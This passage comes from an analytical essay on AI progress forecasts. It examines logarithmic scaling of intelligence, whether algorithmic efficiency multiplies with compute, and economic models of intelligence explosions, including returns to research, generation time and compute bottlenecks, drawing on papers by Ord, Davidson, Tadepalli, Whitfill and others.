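| Hardware | 1.5 | 0.176 |
| Spending | 2.5 | 0.398 |
| Algorithms | 3 | 0.477 |
| All three | 11.25 | 1.051 |

If Altman is right that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, multiplying the inputs only adds to intelligence. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds 2 units of effective compute to a system that starts with 1 unit, and 7.5 to a system that starts with 3.75, but on a logarithmic scale (base 10) it adds 0.477 to both. The factors then no longer amplify one another, which was the main reason to expect their product to grow so fast.

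Like IQ, a logarithmic scale has no true zero, so we can't turn these gains into percentages. If compute grew tenfold every year for ten years, a system might go from 26 to 36 on the scale, a rise of 38%. If we measured compute in units of 10²⁰ operations instead of single operations, the same growth would still be 10 steps, but it would go from 6 to 16, a rise of 167%.

*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* supports the logarithmic relationship by comparing how AI models and people perform on tests. Models typically go from failing a benchmark to nearly solving it over about a tenfold rise in effective training compute. People's chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. The post treats these two ranges as equivalent, which gives 50 IQ points per tenfold rise in effective compute. A project that gives IQ questions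 to AI models found gains of only 15 to 20 points a year, while effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. The author regards that as a lower bound, because a model with very uneven abilities takes longer to raise its overall score.

A commenter on the post objected that developers choose how hard a benchmark is and don't release one that models have already solved, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. The author replied that the curves are symmetrical and similar in width only on a logarithmic scale, so that scale gives the simplest description. This is a fair defence of the scale, but the objection is stronger against the figure of 50 points, because the width of a benchmark's curve depends on how its designers mixed easy and hard questions.

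The same curves show that progress on some tasks can be fast even if intelligence grows only with the logarithm of compute. When a model's chance of success rises from 10% to 90%, its odds of success rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. If that takes ten times as much compute, the model has gained one step of intelligence on Altman's scale, but its odds have grown far more than its compute. As in the Rasch model, each equal gain in intelligence multiplies the odds by the same factor, until the AI succeeds nearly every time and has little left to gain on that test.

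### What another step is worth

Altman claims that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential", and concludes that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. His argument doesn't require intelligence to grow faster than linearly.

Suppose each equal step in intelligence triples the value of an AI system, from 1 to 3, then 9, then 27. Value then grows exponentially with intelligence. Super-exponential growth requires the multiple to rise. If it rose from 3 to 4 to 5, value would go from 1 to 3, then 12, then 60.

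Ordinary exponential growth in value would be enough to make the trends multiply again, because an exponential undoes a logarithm. If every tenfold rise in effective compute triples value, then value is proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.48. Gains in hardware, spending and algorithms then multiply value, but with a smaller exponent than in K × I × C.

Altman's conclusion about investment could therefore be right even if his premise is too strong. By DeepMind's figures, a tenfold rise in effective compute takes 2.5 times the spending, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving. If value tripled with each tenfold rise, it would outpace spending without growing super-exponentially.

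Altman offers no evidence for the stronger claim. To support it, someone would have to measure value, such as the hours of expert work a system saves, over at least three equal steps and find that it grew by a larger multiple each time. Revenue would be a worse measure because it also rises when companies find new customers for the same model.

There is some reason to expect large jumps in value at particular points, because a model that goes from almost no chance of solving an important problem to an even chance makes a new kind of work possible. The logarithm post predicts that the first systems to solve problems at a new level of difficulty will find many easy wins, but that the value of solving problems at that level may drop once such systems are common.

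The economy has so far shown nothing like super-exponential growth. Noah Smith, who argued in March 2026 that superintelligence had already arrived, writes in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (July 2026) that productivity growth had been decent but not amazing and that AI had not significantly disrupted employment. Some people he discusses blame governance and other frictions, while others suspect that intelligence has diminishing returns. National statistics can't settle the matter yet, since even something that doubles every few months has little effect on them while it is small, but the burden of proof is on Altman given what they show so far.

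### Is algorithmic efficiency a true multiplier?

All of these forecasts treat better algorithms as a multiplier that is the same at any scale. A method that is three times as efficient would then save a student with one chip the same proportion of compute as it saves OpenAI. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it fails for the most important advances.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, an average gain of 2.5 times a year. To find out where the gain came from, researchers later removed newer components from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components made less than a twofold difference.

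Multiplying the components' separate gains, including the gain from a newer overall design, also overestimated their combined effect. It predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but all of them together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Two improvements can overlap. For instance, if both make training more stable, the second adds less once the first is in place.

Gundlach and colleagues then included other researchers' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested themselves, such as better data, and got a combined gain of about 76 times. This is probably too high, because they multiplied those estimates together even though they had shown that gains can overlap. It is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

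Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time. Transformers, which replaced them, can process a whole passage in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

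Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives this breakdown:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
| --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6 times |
| All three | About 3,360 times |

The first two rows depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Someone with a small computer would have gained far less. At 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, less than hardware did.

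This makes the rate of algorithmic progress depend on which older model a forecaster uses for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year, with 4.1 times as much compute each time. The transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, even though the algorithm hasn't changed. Its advantage over a slightly older transformer stays at a factor of 2. A forecaster who used the LSTM would multiply 4.1 by 1.63 and report that effective compute was growing by a factor of 6.7 a year. But the 63% isn't a separate trend, because it comes entirely from the growth in compute.

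The experiments have serious limits. Chinchilla was more than 2,000 times the size of the largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained, so the figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them at large scale as they have on transformers. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

Earlier evidence also points the other way. *Algorithmic progress in language models* allowed for algorithms changing how steeply error falls with scale, and found a negligible effect. But it used historical models, and compute and algorithms improved together over that history, so their effects are hard to separate. The controlled comparison of LSTMs and transformers is better evidence on this point, even though its scale was small.

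*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger challenge. It reports that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, and its performance is a fixed and fairly modest target. So developers have made large gains that don't depend on ever-larger training runs, and these gains are larger than one would expect from the small ones that Gundlach and colleagues measured for newer components.

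Cunningham and colleagues also respond to the scale experiments directly. They accept that capability may not be a simple product of algorithmic efficiency, A, and training compute, T, and suggest an alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

With A at 10 and T at 4, a plain product gives 40 but this formula gives 16, and better algorithms don't help until compute grows. Once T reaches 10, both formulas give 100. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for different improvements. This is a good reason not to treat the historical link between algorithms and compute as a law of nature. But it doesn't justify forecasts that extend both trends separately, because those forecasts rely on the same history.

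### How errors compound

Small errors in the yearly figures become enormous when forecasters multiply the trends and extend them for a decade. The second row of this table shows the result if each of DeepMind's three figures is 20% too high.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth in ten years | Time to a millionfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's figures | 11.25 times | 32 billion times | 5.7 years |
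| All three are 20% too high | 6.5 times | 140 million times | 7.4 years |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 22.5 times | 33 trillion times | 4.4 years |

The three 20% errors divide the ten-year total by 237. Using 6 instead of 3 for algorithms, which is within Genewein's range, multiplies it by 1,024. Either change moves the date of a millionfold gain by less than two years. Forecasts of when compute will reach a given level are therefore much more reliable than forecasts of how much there will be in a given year.

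The error in capability could also be much smaller than the error in compute. If each thousandfold rise in compute produces one GPT-sized jump, DeepMind's figures imply 3.5 jumps in ten years and the lower figures imply 2.7. A forecast of the number of AI workers would then be off by a factor of 237, but a forecast of each worker's ability would be off by less than one model generation.

Independent errors would partly cancel. If each figure were typically off by 20% in a random direction, the ten-year total would typically be off by a factor of about 24 instead of 237. But if algorithmic gains depend on compute, the errors aren't independent, and a forecaster who overestimates spending will also overestimate algorithmic gains.

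## When does feedback between the factors lead to an intelligence explosion?

In forecasts that multiply separate trends, each trend continues at the same rate however capable AI becomes, so the product of the trends also grows at a steady rate. An intelligence explosion can happen only if better AI makes at least one of the factors grow faster.

Suppose knowledge, inventiveness and compute all start at 1, and S feeds back into some of them. Each factor with feedback gains 0.1 a year at first, 0.2 a year once S has doubled, 0.3 once it has tripled, and so on. The other factors stay at 1.

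| Factors with feedback | Growth of S if the factors multiply | Growth of S if they add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Steady, about 10% a year | Steady, about 3% a year |
| Two | Infinite after ten years | Steady, about 7% a year |
| All three | Infinite after five years | Steady, about 10% a year |

With feedback on only one factor, neither the product nor the sum explodes. With feedback on two or three, the product reaches infinity within a decade, while the sum grows at a steady rate. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must have stopped working by then. The result also depends on the exponents. If S were the cube root of the product, feedback on all three factors would give steady growth of about 10% a year. The example also ignores that improvements usually get harder to find, and most of the serious disagreement is about how much harder.

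### Early versions of the feedback argument

Good described the feedback in 1965 but gave no equation for it. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave one in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Computing speeds double every two years. If AI systems do the research behind those doublings, faster computers also make faster researchers. Once the systems match people, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that one year, then six months, then three months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

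Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls this argument the most compelling one for a singularity, which he defines as infinite change in finite time. But he distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If simulated minds and their surroundings sped up equally, the minds might notice nothing, while outside observers would soon be unable to follow events. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a literal singularity, though he adds that today's computers are extremely far from physical limits. The argument is weaker where it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, because chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace.

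Bostrom's 2014 book allows for this with a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that people and the system put into improving it. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so optimisation power rises with the system's intelligence. The outcome then depends on recalcitrance:

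| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Growth |
| --- | --- |
| Doubles | Linear, the same amount each year |
| Stays the same | Exponential |
| Halves | Infinite in finite time |

The ratio helps organise the question but doesn't help much in answering it. Nobody has measured recalcitrance except by how much progress a given effort produced, which is what the ratio is supposed to predict.

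Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* examines the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability a system gets by applying the ability it has just gained. Suppose a system gains 10 points in its first round of self-improvement. If each round's gain is 90% of the last, the gains are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, and their total never exceeds 100 points. If each gain is 110% of the last, the total grows without limit.

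Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence. Our ancestors' abilities rose enormously, apparently without natural selection taking exponentially longer to produce each gain. This counts against the idea that minds at around our level are close to some natural maximum. It isn't much help in estimating the returns to AI research, because natural selection doesn't become more effective when brains improve, and because AI engineers may have already found the easiest improvements.

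### Research labour as compute times efficiency

More recent work borrows an equation from the economics of innovation. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the model, and several objections to it, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It starts with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Jones used A for the general level of technology. In the AI version, it is the efficiency of AI software, or how much research a system can do with a given amount of compute. The left side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. The other symbols are:

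- L is research labour, the total amount of research effort.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, they make it only 41% faster.
- β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. At β = 0.3, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by 19% if the amount of labour stays the same.

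With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises. Jones thought that economies had escaped this because technology allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers. AI could provide a much faster way to get them:

L = C × A

Here C is the compute available for running AI researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate L by dividing the number of tokens OpenAI can generate in a day (about 10 trillion) by the number a model uses on a task that takes a human researcher a day (about 500,000). The result is 20 million AI researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's systems. If new software did the same work with half as many tokens, the same chips could run twice as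 many AI researchers.

Putting C × A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

A now appears twice, because better software both provides more researchers and makes the next idea harder to find. Since (C × A)^λ equals C^λ × A^λ, multiplying it by A^(1−β) gives A an exponent of λ + 1 − β.

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). As A grows, this rate rises if λ is greater than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal, which makes growth exponential. A bigger stock of compute raises the growth rate but doesn't change which of these happens. At λ = 0.5, ten times the compute initially makes progress about three times as fast, but the growth rate still falls over time if β is 0.7.

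### Two values of β

A fairly small change in β may make the difference between speeding up and slowing down. In this table, λ is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.15 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 3.5 years |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 years | 20 years |
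| Time for 20 doublings (about 1 million-fold) | 7.2 years | 101 years |
| Time for infinitely many | 7.7 years | Never |

The ratio between one doubling time and the next is 2^(β−λ), so it depends only on the gap between β and λ. For the first few years the two cases look much alike. The second doubling takes 10.4 months in one and 13.8 in the other, and a forecaster with noisy data could easily mistake either for steady yearly doubling.

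The date at which efficiency becomes infinite is just as sensitive. It is 7.7 years away if λ is larger than β by 0.2, as in the left-hand column, 15 years away if the gap is 0.1, and 29 years away if the gap is 0.05. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) treats the date as a range of possibilities, because a single curve can't show how uncertain the date is or how soon an observer could tell acceleration from ordinary exponential growth.

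The same paper describes an earlier forecast that failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population, and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Their curve described the past well, but growth slowed when people started having fewer children. Although a long record of accelerating growth is good evidence that a feedback loop exists, it is very weak evidence about when the loop will stop.

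### More copies and better copies

Ord describes this as a model of a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. A measures efficiency, so a rise in A provides more AI researchers, but not cleverer ones. He also considers it something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent as well, and presumably would if that helped more.

It is a lower bound only if AI can already do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines what happens if AI can't. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides research into many tasks and lets AI do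 only some of them.

His model has two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of compute. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 in his main estimate, so a lot of progress on one task only partly makes up for a lack of it on another.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. At his elasticity, AI that can do half the tasks could raise output at most sixfold over what people produce alone, even with unlimited efficiency. AI that can do 90% of the tasks could raise it at most about 370-fold. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks. AI that can supply the equivalent of 100 researchers can at most double the output of a team of 100 people, even if it can do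 every task.

In the long run, the slower kind of progress determines the growth rate, so an explosion requires both kinds to be fast enough. This is close to a weakest-link rule. The model does multiply compute by efficiency, as Jones's equation with AI labour does, but multiplying two inputs at one stage doesn't guarantee that the final result behaves like a product.

### Is software feedback strong enough?

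In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether software improvements alone could keep accelerating once AI had fully automated AI research, with no extra chips. The answer depends on the returns to research, r, which is λ divided by β. It gives the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research input doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of research supplies more than enough new AI labour for the next, and progress speeds up. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is a different number but is also above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.)

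In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, also from 2025, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software feedback would be enough at about 50%, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war. They cite an estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden that r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and at 3.45 for capability, though the capability estimate is very uncertain. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of cases.

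The 50% and 49% estimates rely on overlapping evidence about how fast algorithms have improved, so their near agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Tadepalli found that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than knowing all his other inputs.

Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, are somewhat more confident. They rely on Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across these areas, Chan and colleagues get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as now after about 17 months.

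A λ of 1.40 is odd, though, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Jones's equation normally limits λ to 1, since researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speedup takes 23 months instead of 17. So the conclusion still holds, but the speed depends on λ and β separately, while the condition for acceleration depends only on their ratio.

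The size of r also matters much more than whether it is above 1. The next table applies the same method to the different estimates, with λ at 1 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| r | Source | Gain in efficiency before progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli | 2 quadrillion-fold | 7.6 years |
| 1.2 | Davidson and Houlden | 1 million-fold | 3.1 years |
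| 1.39 | Average used by Chan and colleagues | 3,900-fold | 1.9 years |
| 1.9 | Highest central estimate from Ho and Whitfill | 130-fold | 1.2 years |

Davidson and colleagues think software could improve effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits. At Tadepalli's central estimate, the equations produce an explosion, but progress becomes ten times as fast only after a 2-quadrillion-fold gain, which is more than 15 orders of magnitude. If Davidson and colleagues are right, software would reach its limits first. Someone who says there is a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion should therefore also say how fast progress has to become to count as one.

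None of these estimates deserves much trust. Ho and Whitfill say that research on the question has used flawed data and models. Only one of the three areas they studied has a 90% interval entirely above 1. They estimated research labour by counting the people who published papers, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. The data also come from years when training compute was growing quickly, so some gains attributed to software may have come from scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found with transformers. That would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make them too low.

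There is also very little evidence that the equations hold at the speeds in question, since economists have tested them on growth of a few per cent a year. Replacing a few thousand human researchers with 20 million AI researchers would multiply labour by thousands almost at once. If λ stayed at 0.5, a 10,000-fold increase in labour would make progress 100 times as fast before any feedback began, but nobody has observed λ over an increase anywhere near that large.

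### How much of the research AI has to do

All the estimates of r above, except Tadepalli's, assume that AI does all of the research. In practice people and AI will both contribute for a while. If they can do each other's work, their labour adds:

L = H + C × A

If human labour, H, supplies 90 of 100 units of research labour and AI supplies the other 10, doubling AI's efficiency raises the total only to 110. The feedback is then about a tenth as strong as it would be if AI did all the research. Progress can accelerate through software efficiency alone only if AI's share of research labour exceeds 1/r. This threshold is 83% when r is 1.2 and 72% when r is 1.39.

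Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, AI systems were writing over 80% of approved code by May 2026. The share of research and development work that they completed with only high-level human supervision was lower, though it rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Neither number measures AI's share of research labour exactly, since writing code is only part of research, and an AI system can contribute a lot to work it doesn't complete by itself. The 26% is probably the better guide. It is well below either threshold, but at that rate of increase it might not stay there for long. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains had not reached the level needed for an explosion but were probably getting close.

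Research can speed up even below the threshold if AI's share of the tasks keeps rising, because each task AI takes over adds research labour on top of the gains from better software. This acceleration lasts only until there are no more tasks to take over, unless the feedback has become strong enough by then to sustain it. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Feedback that doesn't meet this definition is much more common. For example, programmers have used computers to design better computers for decades.

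### Generation time

In Jones's equation, growth either stays at or below an exponential rate or becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord shows that this is a result of using powers of A, and that other equations allow something in between. One of them is:

dA/dt = A × log(A)

This could apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers rose, because they could use more of each other's results. If A starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and about 1.1 million after three (with natural logarithms). It eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is therefore not enough to conclude that a singularity is coming.

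More importantly, the equations above treat improvement as continuous, with each gain in efficiency immediately helping to produce the next. In reality, researchers have to design a system, train it and deploy it before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and each generation adds A². If A instead grows continuously at a rate of A² per unit of time, it becomes infinite after one unit. With generations of three months, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in 15 months. But if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, there are only finitely many generations before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date.

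Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the improvements add up to an unlimited total and the generation times add up to a finite one. Generations of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, as in Solomonoff's argument, add up to four years. Generations of 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. Their total takes more than 12,000 generations to reach ten years, but it grows without limit. If the generation times have a finite total, adding just 1 to A in each generation is enough for a singularity.

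Real generation times seem very unlikely to approach zero. Training a leading model takes about three months. An AI system can rewrite the software that manages its prompts and tools within seconds, but it soon runs out of useful changes unless the model itself improves. Eth and Davidson considered systems that shorten the generation time by making their successors quicker to train, but Ord expects that to reach a limit too.

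He thinks growth in a plausible explosion would be exponential at first, at the speed of human research, and would speed up as AI takes over and the generation time falls. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate. It would then level off as the technology reaches its limits.

This prevents efficiency from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it reduces the danger very little. If efficiency doubled every generation and the minimum generation time were a month, efficiency would rise about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord says that making AI research ten times as fast could be dangerous even with no further acceleration, since society would get a decade's worth of change every year. His result is useful in practice because generation time is easy to observe. He suggests requiring leading companies to report it, and it would be much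 easier to check than λ or β.

Ord also answers part of the measurement problem. Whether we measure a quantity or its logarithm affects whether growth counts as exponential, but not whether there is a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite at a certain date, so does its logarithm.

Other choices of measure do affect it. If a system goes longer and longer without making a mistake, the average time between its mistakes might become infinite, while its accuracy only reaches 100%. METR's time horizon has a similar problem, because a system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests but might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

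### Software, chip technology and chip production

Even if software feedback alone is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion, AI could improve the supply of compute. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips to run more AI.

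| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for improvement in effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | About 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to change factories and make a new stock of chips | 65% | 75% | About 6 more |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% | About 5 more, or 14 with all the sun's energy |

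These percentages are judgements, but some evidence supports them. Each doubling of research on hardware has produced about five doublings in computing per dollar. Part of that research input was equipment rather than thinking, so the returns to AI labour alone would be lower, but they would have to be much lower to fall below one. For chip production, if robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in their design raises the returns above one. This argument ignores shortages of raw materials, which Davidson and colleagues expect innovation to overcome, as it usually has.

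Multiplication matters much more with several loops than with one, because two loops that would each slow down alone can accelerate together. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, each doubling of software efficiency takes 15% longer than the last when only software improves. If compute also improves, following the same equation from the same starting value and speed, research labour is still C × A, but it quadruples each time both factors double. Their growth rate becomes proportional to A^(2λ−β), or A^0.3, so each doubling takes only 81% as long as the last.

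If research labour were C + A instead, the exponent would stay at −0.2 and both would slow down. This example is the strongest argument for taking the product seriously when discussing growth. It is also more realistic than the opening example because it allows for ideas getting harder to find.

The example treats the two loops as equally fast, but chips take much longer. Although a factory can start making a new design within weeks, Davidson and colleagues estimate from the growth of Nvidia's sales that making as many AI chips as already exist would take about 12 months. Software could go through four generations in that time. The chip loops may therefore make a slowing software loop accelerate, but this would take years, and the machines and factories they depend on would be visible long before the effect was large.

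## What happens when one factor stops growing?

Because software can improve much faster than chip production, AI companies could end up with vastly more research labour and hardly any more compute. Suppose that research needs only these two inputs, that both start at 1 with equal weight, and that labour grows while compute stays at 1. This is how much research gets done under different rules:

| Rule | Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
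| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | Infinite | 50.5 | About 500,000 | None |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| In between | 0.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.5 | 1.98 | Just under 2 | 2 |
| Smallest input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forecast depends almost entirely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Adding labour can raise output without limit if the elasticity is 1 or above, but only up to a ceiling if it is below 1.

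The ceiling can be high, though, reaching 512 times the starting output at an elasticity of 0.9. It also depends on compute's weight. If that weight in the harmonic mean were 10% instead of 50%, the ceiling would be 10 times the starting output instead of 2. Someone who calls compute a bottleneck could therefore mean that research will barely speed up or that it will speed up several hundredfold.

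### Compute and labour at AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If compute and researchers replace each other easily, the companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee.

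The companies did buy far more compute, and the first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. But researchers may need to run experiments on models close to the size of the best ones, and those models kept growing. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

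The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, the leading models need 100 times as much of it, and a company with the same staff and wages buys 100 times as much compute for research. Measured in raw compute, a tenfold fall in price led to a hundredfold rise in purchases, so the elasticity is 2. But a full-sized experiment now costs ten times as much and the company runs as many as before, so the elasticity measured in experiments is 0.

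Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their headcounts didn't separate researchers from other staff. They also assumed that every company always spent a third as much on research compute as on training, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of full-sized experiments a company can run never changes, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this change takes the estimate from above 1 to below it, and 1 is the value that matters most in their theory.

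That theory adds a condition to the feedback equation. With compute fixed, there are three cases:

- If the elasticity is above 1, software progress can keep accelerating whenever r, the returns to research, is above 1, as in the models that ignore compute for experiments.
- If it is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, r has to be above 2, because doubling labour raises total research effort by only 41%. Even the highest central estimate that Ho and Whitfill found for software, 1.9, falls short of this.
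- If it is below 1, acceleration can't last unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Tadepalli left experimental compute out of his model, so his 49% chance of an explosion doesn't allow for this obstacle. But acceleration that eventually stops could still last long enough to be dangerous. If the elasticity is only slightly below 1, the ceiling may be so high that other limits matter first.

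Much of this depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The work of Gundlach and colleagues on transformers gives evidence both ways. A laboratory that could train only small models would have seen that transformers had a modest advantage over older networks, but might have missed how much that advantage grew with scale. However, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the growth in this advantage by extrapolating from very small models.

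### Choosing better experiments

Inventiveness could replace some compute by helping researchers choose more informative experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much compute this saves. AI models worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research, with 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI model wrote the code. The coding model was the same in every run so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison.

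The tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar task that they didn't use. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, ranging from 1.5 billion in Chinese to 12 million in Zulu, and has to choose 500 million tokens to train a small model. The model's score depends equally on all nine languages. There are far too many possible selections to try them all, so the researcher has to guess which experiments will be worth the computing time.

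They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same conditions. If the best expert attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

This is good evidence that inventiveness can replace compute over a moderate range. Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' computing time to do equally well, and the leading models' multiplier had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final results, measured against the experts', doubled only about every 15 months and showed no acceleration. The models' speed at reaching a good result is improving much faster than their ability to improve on that result. That ability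 matters more for an intelligence explosion, because a laboratory gains little from repeatedly finding the same improvement with less compute.

The tasks were also unusually convenient because the researcher could check any proposed solution against a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts had never attempted the harder version. The drop is still in the expected direction, and real research rarely comes with a reliable score.

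The models also didn't invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 submissions with the published literature, and it found no new components. A check of about 1,600 more experiments from the most successful runs gave the same result. But the experts' official submissions contained no inventions either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little time and compute to make inventing worthwhile.

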